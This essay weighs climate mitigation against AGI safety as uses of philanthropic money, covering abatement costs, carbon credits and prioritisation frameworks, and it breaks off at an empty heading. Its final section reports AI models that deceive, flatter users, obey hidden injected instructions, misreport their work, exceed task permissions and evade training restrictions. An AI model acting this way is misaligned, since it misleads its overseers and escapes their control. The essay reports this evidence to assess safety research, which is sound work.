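# Comparing climate mitigation and AGI safety as uses of resources

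## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

Climate mitigation is action that cuts greenhouse gas emissions or removes the gases from the air, as opposed to adapting to warming. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI safety work is the technical research, testing and policy work intended to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The two fields have few methods in common, but they draw on some of the same resources. Foundations and governments can fund work in either field, and graduates can make a career in either. Money and working years that go to one can't go to the other, so people who take both problems seriously have to compare them.

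Climate mitigation and AGI safety are hard to compare because people know much more about what climate mitigation achieves. An engineer can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a wind farm will keep out of the air, but nobody can put a comparable figure on the effect of a grant for AI safety research.

### The argument and the reply

One argument for putting climate first starts from this difference:

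1. People know what the main mitigation options are and can measure what each achieves.
2. Nobody knows which AGI safety interventions work, or can measure how far they reduce the danger.
3. Resources should go where people understand their effect.
4. Therefore resources should go to climate mitigation ahead of AGI safety work.

The premise about mitigation has good support. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that climate work has a clear success metric, the quantity of emissions, which makes it easier to identify the approaches worth pursuing. Its examples include the nuclear power stations that several countries built in the 1970s and 1980s, the German subsidies that helped to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, and the one-third fall in British emissions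 per person since 2007. It finds progress on AI safety much harder to judge. However, people can count emissions far more reliably than they can estimate the harm those emissions do. 80,000 Hours cites a reanalysis of one prominent economic model of warming, in which the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%.

Some critics of AGI safety work doubt its premise as well as its measurability. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a paper by a non-governmental organisation, describes the future existence of AGI as a speculative assumption and objects that the schools of thought behind long-term AI risk receive "outsized resources". Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls making a similar complaint in Vox in 2015, when he feared that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited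 means, were neglecting poor people and animals for a technology that did not exist. Eleven years later he considers it obvious that he was wrong (he now works for the grantmaker once named Open Philanthropy, which he had earlier profiled). He changed his mind mostly about whether the technology would matter. As evidence that early safety work was worthwhile, he names people who founded a research field or an organisation. This shows that they had influence, but he does not estimate how much they reduced the danger.

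Giving What We Can's *Is climate change the world’s biggest problem?* (2022), a report for donors, mentions a version of the third premise's principle among the reasons for concentrating on people alive today: nobody really knows how to influence the distant future, so donors should prefer "more concrete and predictable outcomes". The report does not use this principle to compare climate with AI, and it counts climate as important on both short and long views.

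The reply takes the same form:

1. Some events are improbable but would be so costly that the expected loss from them is still large.
2. Preparing for such an event can be worth the price even when nobody can say how much the preparation will help. Pandemics are the usual example.
3. A catastrophe caused by AGI is an event of this kind.
4. Therefore uncertainty about what AGI safety work achieves is no sufficient reason to leave it unfunded.

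The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives another reason for acting without a track record. It distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which end in human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People learn to manage most dangers by making mistakes and correcting them, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. A funder who insists on seeing the intervention work first can therefore get only partial evidence, from smaller failures and tests. Grey and Segerie add that people disagree about how to divide attention between existential risks and less severe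 ones.

The reply establishes only that AGI safety deserves some resources, which is compatible with the argument's conclusion that climate mitigation ranks higher. A person could accept the reply in full and still spend nine-tenths of a budget on solar power. To reverse the ranking, a defender of AGI safety work also needs claims about how probable the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much of it an extra dollar might prevent.

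### Hinton's remark and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had just left Google when Reuters interviewed him on 5 May 2023. In the interview, published in the South China Morning Post as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*, he gave both sides of the dispute. He said it was very easy to recommend what to do about climate change: "you just stop burning carbon." For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do." He called climate change a huge risk too, but thought AI "might end up being more urgent".

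Hinton therefore accepts the argument's point about understanding but not its conclusion about priority. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) collects other remarks he made in the same weeks that explain why. He considered AI an existential risk, close enough that people should already be working very hard and putting "a lot of resources" into finding a remedy. He held this view even though, as he told a conference, he was not sure that a solution existed. He treated ignorance as something that money can reduce. On this view, a funder of AGI safety first buys knowledge about which interventions might work, and the lack of that knowledge is part of the case for spending.

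An interview is weak evidence, and Hinton gave neither a probability nor a cost. His contrast also makes climate sound simpler than it is, since knowing that the world must stop burning carbon is different from knowing how to get governments and firms to stop. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both are mainly policy problems, held back more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical solutions. If that is right, the gap in understanding between the two fields is narrower than Hinton suggested, because both would depend on political campaigns whose results are hard to predict.

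On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics and climate change. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, also compared AI risks to pandemics. He said the public had given pandemics no thought before COVID-19, and he thought it was not too early to build institutions so that AI risks would not be a similar surprise.

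The statement is good evidence that many informed people, some with a commercial interest in AI, regarded the stakes as comparable to those of a pandemic. Its signatories made no claim about what safety spending would achieve, and they did not rank AI against climate change. Climate change is not one of their two examples, but they introduced the examples with "such as", so they did not rule it out.

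### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Many people in philanthropy use three factors to judge where the next dollar would do the most good, since urgency alone is not enough to decide this. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is a later, quantitative version of it.

- **Scale** is how much good would follow from solving the problem.
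- **Tractability**, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is how few resources the problem already receives, and so how large a percentage increase one more dollar is.

The factors multiply. The writer of *formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets them out as ratios:

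> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentage solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar, which may differ greatly from the average good done per dollar so far.

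In an invented example, a donor has $100,000 to give and two problems are equally large, so that solving one percentage point of either is worth 10 units of good.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 10 units | 10 units |
| Percentage points solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Existing spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
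| Increase that $100,000 represents | 0.01% | 1% |
| Good done by the $100,000 | 0.05 units | 0.2 units |

Problem B is 25 times less tractable but 100 times more neglected, so the donor does four times as much good there. But the result depends on the figure of 0.02. If the true figure were below 0.005, the donor would do better with problem A.

The 80,000 Hours method would give the same answer if specialists had estimated the 0.02 rather than measured it, by giving a 10% chance that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2 points and a 90% chance that it solves nothing. Under this method, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. Anyone who accepts this way of counting has to reject, at least as a general rule, the premise that resources should go where people understand their effect.

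A weaker form of the premise still holds. 80,000 Hours starts from the assumption that an intervention is not very effective and moves away from it only as far as the evidence warrants. A poorly studied intervention therefore gets a low estimate because most ideas fail, with no separate penalty for uncertainty. Much of the disagreement is about how low the estimate for AGI safety work should be. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours also advises against trusting small differences. It is reasonably confident only when one problem comes out about 100 times better than another, and would treat the fourfold difference in the table as a close call.

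In 2024, 80,000 Hours compared climate change and AI by scale, neglectedness and tractability. It ranked AI higher because it judged that the differences in scale and neglectedness outweigh climate change's apparent advantage in tractability, which comes from a clear metric and tested solutions. Climate change was the less neglected problem, with climate finance already above $1.2 trillion a year. The judgement about scale depends mainly on the chance of human extinction, which 80,000 Hours puts below one in a million for the direct effects of climate change and far higher for AI. A reader who rejects the estimate for AI therefore has little reason to accept the ranking.

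### Measurement, size and direction

"Understanding" an effect may mean being able to measure it well, knowing that it is large, or knowing that it is good rather than harmful. The argument for climate mitigation is most persuasive when all three are true, but often only some of them are.

A well-measured option can have a low return. A subsidy might verifiably prevent 1,000 tonnes of emissions when another scheme would probably prevent 50,000 for the same money. A high return in the past also does not guarantee a high one now. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which has excellent evidence behind it, but which governments and large foundations already pursue vigorously, so a new donor may find little left to do. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* qualifies this slightly. Existing spending lowers the marginal return only if other things are equal,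 so a crowded cause can still beat a neglected one if it is important or tractable enough. The trillion dollars already going to climate is therefore a reason to expect lower returns there, but donors still have to check whether particular climate projects are exceptions.

Large effects can also be very hard to measure. As 80,000 Hours points out, nobody can count the people a breakthrough in physics will eventually help, but this does not make such breakthroughs unimportant.

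The reply depends most on whether AGI safety work helps or harms. Preparation with an uncertain effect looks like insurance as long as the worst result is wasted money, but work in a new field can also do damage. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who enters a field in its early years may do harm by shaping it badly, and it describes AI safety as having been such a field about a decade ago. Suppose that in the invented example, besides the one-in-ten chance of solving 0.2 points, there were a three-in-ten chance of making problem B worse by 0.1 points. The expected effect of a 1% increase would fall from 0.02 to −0.01 points, and the donor should keep the money. A defender of the reply therefore has to show that AGI safety work helps on balance, even if nobody can say by how much.

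It is clearer that cutting emissions helps, since less carbon dioxide means less warming. But whether it does good overall can depend on whose welfare counts. 80,000 Hours quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes on wild animal suffering and favours mitigation. He put the chance that climate change is good on balance at about 50%, considering only animal suffering on Earth over the next few centuries.

### Governments, foundations and careers

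A government spends enough to change how much good an additional dollar does in each area. In principle, it should fund the most productive use first and continue until another dollar would do equal good in every use, which normally means funding both climate mitigation and AGI safety. Giving What We Can thinks that society should spend far more on climate change, but that an individual donor may do more good elsewhere, given what others already spend. These views are consistent because the first concerns society's total spending, while the second concerns the effect of an additional donation.

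A foundation is usually closer to the donor's position. It takes government and market spending as given and looks for gaps in it. If the foundation is large or coordinates with other funders, 80,000 Hours recommends that it think about the whole portfolio and ask which way the group's allocation should move, rather than search for a single best cause.

People choosing a career can work on only one or two problems at a time, so their choice also depends on how well the work suits them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which is enough to outweigh a considerable difference between causes. Fit matters less to people who plan to earn money and donate it. Timing also matters. Johannes Ackva, a grantmaker who works on climate, told 80,000 Hours that much of the path of policy, technology and emissions could be essentially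 fixed within 10 to 15 years. People tend to be most useful after a decade or more in a field, so a graduate who starts on climate now might reach that point after the best opportunities have passed.

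## Estimating what climate money achieves

Someone with $10,000 to give can estimate its effect on the climate in four steps. The donor chooses a measure, such as sealing leaks at gas wells, and finds its abatement cost, the cost of preventing one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions or the equivalent in other gases. The donor then checks for additionality, meaning that the result would not have happened without the money. Finally, the donor converts tonnes into damage avoided using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the monetary value of the harm that one more tonne does.

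Suppose that abatement costs $20 per tonne, that there is a 40% chance nobody else would have paid for it, and that the social cost of carbon is $190 per tonne. A $10,000 donation then pays for 500 tonnes, of which the donor can expect 200 to be additional. Those 200 tonnes avoid $38,000 of damage, or $3.80 per dollar donated. People know some of these numbers much better than others.

### The cost of a tonne

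An abatement cost is always a comparison with whatever the cleaner option replaces:

> abatement cost = (cost of cleaner option − cost of what it replaces) ÷ (emissions of what it replaces − emissions of cleaner option)

If a wind farm supplies a unit of electricity for $20 more than a coal plant that would have emitted a tonne, the cost is $20 a tonne. If it instead replaces a gas plant that would have emitted 0.4 tonnes, for the same extra $20, the cost is $50 a tonne. Depending on the comparison, the benefit can nearly disappear. Gillingham and Stock (2018), in *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, report that an electric Ford Focus running on coal-fired power has about the same carbon footprint as a Ford Explorer, a much larger petrol vehicle, that averages 25 miles per gallon.

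Economists plot such estimates on a marginal abatement cost curve. They draw each measure as a block and arrange the blocks from cheapest to most expensive. A block's height is the cost per tonne, and its width is the number of tonnes that can be cut at that cost. A government willing to pay $50 a tonne would adopt the measures up to that height, and their combined width shows how much they would cut in total.

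The best-known curve, which the consultancy McKinsey published in 2009, begins with measures that have a negative cost, meaning that they save money as well as cutting emissions. Gillingham and Stock are sceptical of most of these. If insulating a house pays for itself, it is odd that the owner has not already done it. Engineers' estimates also tend to ignore behaviour, such as people turning up the heating once warmth is cheaper. Gillingham and Stock cite a randomised trial of an American programme for home insulation, for which engineering models often show a negative cost. The work cost more than it saved, and the abatement cost was about $350 a tonne, mainly because the engineering models were wrong.

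The most widely used global figures come from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2022 it estimated that options costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions by 2030 to half their 2019 level or lower. Options under $20 a tonne made up more than half of that potential, or over a quarter of 2019 emissions. Much of the potential under $20 came from solar and wind power, energy efficiency, protecting natural ecosystems, and stopping methane leaks from coal mines, oil and gas wells and waste.

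These figures draw on about 175 sources, but the potentials do not necessarily add up. According to its notes, the IPCC's *Overview of mitigation options and their estimated ranges of costs and potentials* assesses each option separately. If a wind farm replaces a coal plant, for example, a home insulation scheme can't also cut that plant's emissions. The overview also leaves out side effects such as cleaner air, which would make many options look better, and obstacles other than cost, which would make many look worse.

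### How much of the potential countries have used

Global emissions have grown since about 2017, despite extensive efforts to cut them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with countries' promises in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*. The 2026 summary, reprinted by the climate news blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a change far too small for UNEP to tell whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

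Even the small fall in emissions in 2025 owed little to clean energy. Fossil fuel emissions rose by 0.4% to 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a news report on the findings. A fall in emissions from land use more than offset this rise, partly because less forest burned than in 2024.

UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming from exceeding 1.6°C. Its lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C by 2100 requires emissions to fall 18% from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5–8% and 11–15% by those years. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies lead to about 2.8°C by 2100. The pledges would lead to 2.6°C. The gap between pledges and policies appears to have narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the US pledge after the country left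 the Paris Agreement.

But the same assessment also reports that emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since, and that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

If a quarter of the world's emissions could be avoided for under $20 a tonne, and governments and firms have mostly not done so, something other than the engineering cost is stopping them. A landowner may earn more by clearing a forest, or a government may fear losing the votes of coal workers. A donor can seldom buy a tonne of cuts for $20, because the donor has to change what a landowner, firm or government does, and no abatement cost curve includes the cost of that.

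### When using a technology makes it cheaper

Gillingham and Stock reviewed more than 50 economic studies to find out what actual policies had cost. The table lists some of these costs in 2017 dollars.

| Policy | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Reforestation | $1–10 |
| Wind energy subsidies | $2–260 |
| Petrol tax | $18–47 |
| Rules on methane flaring | $20 |
| Solar panel subsidies | $140–2,100 |
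| US home insulation programme | $350 |
| Subsidies for battery electric cars | $350–640 |

The ranges are wide partly because places and types of installation differ. A solar panel in south-western Arizona has about twice the potential of one in upstate New York, and large solar farms cost much less per unit of capacity than rooftop panels. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, since they show only how much the studies' main estimates differ.

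The costs in this table are static, which means they cover the life of one project and ignore its influence on later ones. A donor using them would never have paid for solar power. Yet Gillingham and Stock estimate that replacing existing coal power with a large new solar farm cost only about $28 a tonne for plants due to open in 2022, and they think earlier subsidies are part of the reason. Subsidies brought in more customers, which led to more factories, experience and research, and the manufacturers captured only part of the benefit. Gillingham and Stock call a cost that includes such effects a dynamic cost.

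Suppose a government spends $500 million on solar subsidies that directly prevent 1 million tonnes of emissions. The static cost is $500 a tonne. If the subsidies also make solar prices fall sooner, and this leads buyers elsewhere to prevent another 49 million tonnes, the dynamic cost is $10 a tonne.

Germany's solar subsidies in the 2000s are the standard real example. The American Economic Association notes, in its summary of Gillingham and Stock's work, that the programme would have looked hopeless on static costs alone. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), who choose climate grants at the charity Founders Pledge, consider it safe to say that more than 95% of the emissions benefit of cheaper solar will come outside Germany. On that estimate, counting only the emissions cut in Germany would miss nearly all of the benefit.

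The cost of many technologies falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern known as Wright's law. For solar panels the fall is around 20%, so ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of forecast with the models that had long informed climate policy. Those models had projected that solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had projected more than 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Way and colleagues concluded that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage.

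However, people picked solar as an example after it had succeeded. Gillingham and Stock warn that projects in advanced nuclear power and carbon capture have run far over budget, and nobody knew in 2000 which technologies would turn out like solar. It is also hard to say how much of the fall in solar prices the subsidies caused. Additional production also lowers costs less as the industry grows. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by the same percentage, but doubling from one gigawatt takes one more gigawatt, while doubling from 1,000 takes another 1,000. The return on early German spending is therefore a poor guide to what a dollar spent on solar panels would achieve today. Donors who want to repeat that success would need to find a technology at as early a stage as solar was then.

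### What evaluators found when they looked back

Economists can check whether some climate policies worked by comparing emissions with an estimate of what they would have been otherwise. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) did this for about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022. They used a statistical method to find sudden drops in emissions that comparable countries did not share, then looked for policies that started at about the same time. They found 63 successes, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The higher figure is only about 3% of what the world emitted in 2025.

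The method detects large, abrupt changes and misses slow ones, and many of the 63 successes came from several policies acting together, so more than 63 of the 1,500 policies may have worked. Still, large and visible effects seem to be uncommon.

The evidence on carbon pricing, which charges emitters through a tax or tradable permits, is more encouraging. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, pooled 80 evaluations of 21 schemes. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions substantially, by 5% to 21%. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4% to 15%.

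Neither study settles whether the policies were worth their cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) examines that question for 96 changes to US policy. It gives each change a score, where 2 means $2 of benefit, counting everyone affected, per dollar of net cost to the government. Subsidies for wind power and home solar panels generally scored above 2, while most other subsidies, including those for electric cars and efficient appliances, scored around 1. Messages encouraging households to save energy scored above 5 where the local electricity was dirty, and often below 1 where it was clean.

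This is good evidence by the standards of social policy, and AGI safety has nothing like it. But most of it concerns policies, such as a carbon tax, that governments can enact and private donors can't.

A private donor can buy carbon credits, each certifying that a project has cut or removed the equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) reviewed studies covering almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued, and estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a potent industrial greenhouse gas, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for cleaner cooking stoves. The review found no statistically significant reduction from wind farms or improved forest management.

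Additionality is hard to verify because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the credits, and developers earn more credits by claiming they would have been high. Many of the wind farms would probably have been built anyway. If 16% of credits are real, a tonne of actual reductions costs $62.50 when credits sell for $10. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the 40% chance of additionality with 16% lowers the good done per dollar from $3.80 to $1.52.

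### What a tonne is worth

To compare climate with other causes, a donor also needs to know how much good preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide does. Researchers estimate the harm from one extra tonne, called the social cost of carbon, by running a model of the world economy with and without that tonne. They work out how much warmer the tonne makes each future year, how much harm that warming does, and what the harm is worth in today's money.

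The last step, discounting, has a very large effect because much of the damage lies decades or centuries ahead. Damage of $100 in a hundred years counts as about $14 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, $5 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly for ethical reasons, since a high rate gives little weight to people not yet born.

American governments have therefore used very different figures. Gillingham and Stock record about $46 a tonne under President Obama, then $1 at a 7% discount rate or $6 at 3% under the first Trump administration, which also counted only damage within the United States. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a central value of about $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a 2% rate. Its figure was about $120 at 2.5% and about $340 at 1.5%.

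Later academic estimates have mostly been higher. Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation and uncertainties*, combined the published literature with a survey of experts and found an average of $283, with a range from $32 to $874. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the figure above $1,000. They measured the effect of changes in global temperature, where most earlier studies had compared hot and cool years in single countries, and found much greater economic losses. Few economists have adopted a figure that high.

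The US government has meanwhile moved away from using the estimate. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of officials who had maintained it and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it.

Whether the donor's $10,000 gift is worthwhile depends on the value assigned to a tonne. The 200 additional tonnes are worth $9,200 at $46 a tonne, which is less than they cost, and $200,000 at $1,000 a tonne. That value is the same for any two climate projects, so a donor can compare them by tonnes alone, which are the best-measured part of the calculation. Comparing climate with AGI safety also requires the value of a tonne, which is the part that economists dispute most.

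### Advocacy and new technology

Specialist climate donors often don't fund projects that cut emissions directly. Founders Pledge prefers to fund groups that campaign for better policy or for government support of neglected technologies, because it believes a small amount of philanthropy can redirect a much larger amount of public money. In one worked example, Ackva and colleagues assume that advocacy multiplies a donation's effect by 5 to 20.

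Money spent this way affects the atmosphere through a chain of events, and Ackva and colleagues estimate how unsure a funder should be about each event.

| Link in the chain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Would someone else have funded the group? | 3 times |
| Did the group's work change policy, and by how much? | at least 10 times |
| Did the policy do what it was meant to do at home? | 10 times |
| Did it have effects worldwide or over the long run? | 10 times |

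The figure for the first link reflects a chance of additionality that might be 20% or 60%. The second link is harder to estimate, because the most successful campaigners often give politicians ideas that the politicians then present as their own, which leaves no public record of the source. Luck also affects whether a campaign succeeds. Ackva and colleagues give the example of the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, which depended on the vote of one senator, Joe Manchin. Any campaign for it looked much more effective after he agreed than before. The law also illustrates the third link, since Congress cut back many of its clean energy subsidies in 2025.

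Multiplying the four figures gives 3,000, and Ackva and colleagues conclude that a funder should be uncertain about the effect of a typical grant by at least that factor. If the most hopeful estimate were 10 cents a tonne, the least hopeful would be $300 a tonne. They add that waiting will not help much, because the uncertainties are about slow changes in politics and technology and will not be resolved before the money has to be spent.

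The likely range is probably narrower than a factor of 3,000, which separates the case where all four links turn out as badly as possible from the case where all four turn out as well as possible. If the links are independent, as Ackva and colleagues assume, both cases are unlikely, and a good result at one link will usually offset a bad result at another. If each link's factor is the width of a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range spans a factor of about 60. But Ackva and colleagues regard their factors of ten as cautious, and if each were really 30, the combined range would span a factor of about 400. Under any of these assumptions, an estimate of an advocacy grant's cost per tonne is a guess.

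They reply that a funder doesn't need to know the cost per tonne, because the funder has to choose between grants and the same doubts often apply to all of them. For example, one charity might campaign for alternatives to meat and another for cleaner cement. Nobody knows how often advocacy succeeds, but if it rarely does, both charities achieve less, and the ratio between them may hardly change. If the charities achieve *m* × *a* and *m* × *b*, where *m* is the unknown effect of advocacy in general, then *m* cancels when the funder divides one by the other. The comparison depends only on *a* and *b*, and the funder may know something about those, such as how crowded each field is or how fast each technology is likely to get cheaper.

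Founders Pledge has built software to compare ways of dividing a climate grant budget. Its researchers enter their beliefs about what makes a grant effective, and the program randomly generates thousands of possible worlds from those beliefs and calculates how well each budget does in each world. The results rank the budgets and show which uncertainties are worth researching because resolving them might change the ranking. In one illustration, uncertainty about whether campaigns can shift how policymakers think about climate mattered about ten times as much as uncertainty about particular technologies.

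The reasoning is sound, and people use it in many ordinary decisions. An investor can judge that one start-up is more promising than another without being able to value either. But the ranking can be no better than the beliefs behind it, and funders rarely find out whether they were right. Founders Pledge's own researchers think that when someone claims to have found the most effective option in a field of climate philanthropy, the most likely explanation by far is usually a mistake. They also think that working out whether an intervention is effective is less than half the job, because so many other groups and policies already address climate change. A funder must also ask whether other groups would have done the same work, and whether other policies would have prevented the same emissions anyway.

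The reply also works only between options that share their uncertainties. A campaign for cleaner cement has much more in common with a campaign for geothermal energy than with a research project on controlling advanced AI. The cement campaign and the AI project share some doubts about whether the money is additional, and about whether advocacy works if the AI project involves any. The large remaining doubts, about how cement technology will spread and whether the research makes AI safer, are unrelated and do not cancel out. To compare those two grants, a donor needs the absolute estimates that Ackva and colleagues say nobody can make well.

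### How measurable the donor's options are

When people call climate mitigation measurable, they are usually thinking of projects like wind farms, whose output can be metered. At the other extreme is a grant to a campaign group, which affects emissions through a chain of events that nobody can observe in full. Policy evaluations fall in between. They give good estimates of a carbon price's effects, but not of how much a donor's money contributed to its adoption.

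Specialists mostly recommend options whose effects are hard to measure, in part because of that difficulty. Easily measured bargains, like childhood immunisation, tend to have funders already, and much of what remains for private climate donors to buy is carbon credits of doubtful quality. Ackva and colleagues say funders can't avoid these uncertainties, because no option without them comes close to having the greatest impact.

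Climate donors still have advantages over people who fund AGI safety. They have a clear metric, and they can study dozens of past policies, some of which clearly worked, and at least one technology that went from an expensive niche product to a cheap source of power within a working lifetime. These advantages make their guesses better informed, but donors still can't measure how many tonnes of emissions an advocacy grant prevents. A donor who insisted on such measurement would have turned down German solar power in 2000 and would now have to give up most of the climate options that specialists rate highest.

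## Estimating what AI safety money achieves

A climate donor can at least try to count tonnes. AGI safety work has no comparable unit, so someone who gives it $10,000 has to estimate a chain of effects:

1. The money pays for research or policy work that would not have happened without it.
2. The work changes how AI systems behave, or which systems companies release.
3. The change lasts in later, more capable systems.
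4. The chance of a catastrophe falls.

Researchers have often measured changes in how AI systems behave, and they have some evidence that these changes carry over to larger systems. Nobody has measured a fall in the chance of catastrophe. A donor needs evidence for every step from changed behaviour to lower risk, because a training method that works in tests protects nobody if companies don't use it or if it fails in the next generation of systems.

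### Changing how a system behaves

In one recent experiment, AI systems did the safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten alignment failures (ways a system can depart from what its developers or users want). These included deceiving people, agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small AI model that anyone can download and three to five benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score).

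Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and saw the scores before trying again.

Each score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method had to improve results on every one of them to score above zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

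For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

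Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The humans submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing power used for training. That figure, roughly $1,000 to reduce one known failure in one small model, is the nearest thing AGI safety has to an abatement cost. It also leaves out the cost of designing the experiment, and donors have no equivalent of the social cost of carbon to convert the result into harm avoided.

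*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that safeguards in widely used AI systems have a mixed record. Developers' own figures show that attacks using hidden instructions succeeded less often against newer models between May 2024 and August 2025, but the success rate was still fairly high when attackers had ten tries. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks of various kinds on leading models. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, and attackers then look for new ones, so a good score against a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a safeguard will protect people. The report also found little evidence on how safeguards perform across the many ways people use AI.

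### Changing what a company releases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

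Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. This persistence makes a model more useful, but OpenAI had to weigh it against the risk that the model would carry on without permission.

This is good evidence that safety tests can change a commercial decision, but much weaker evidence about what donations achieve. OpenAI ran the tests itself and had business reasons to act on them, since customers don't want software that misreports its work. It was also under scrutiny because its models had evaded controls earlier in the year. Outside research may have supplied some of the methods or trained some of the staff, but neither report documents this.

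It is also unclear how much danger the decision prevented. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls it a cancellation, while other coverage leaves open a later release. If the release is only delayed, the benefit depends on whether OpenAI fixes the problems in the meantime. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent accidents inside the company. Earlier in September, another OpenAI model had got around a restriction on internet access during training.

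### Changing the law

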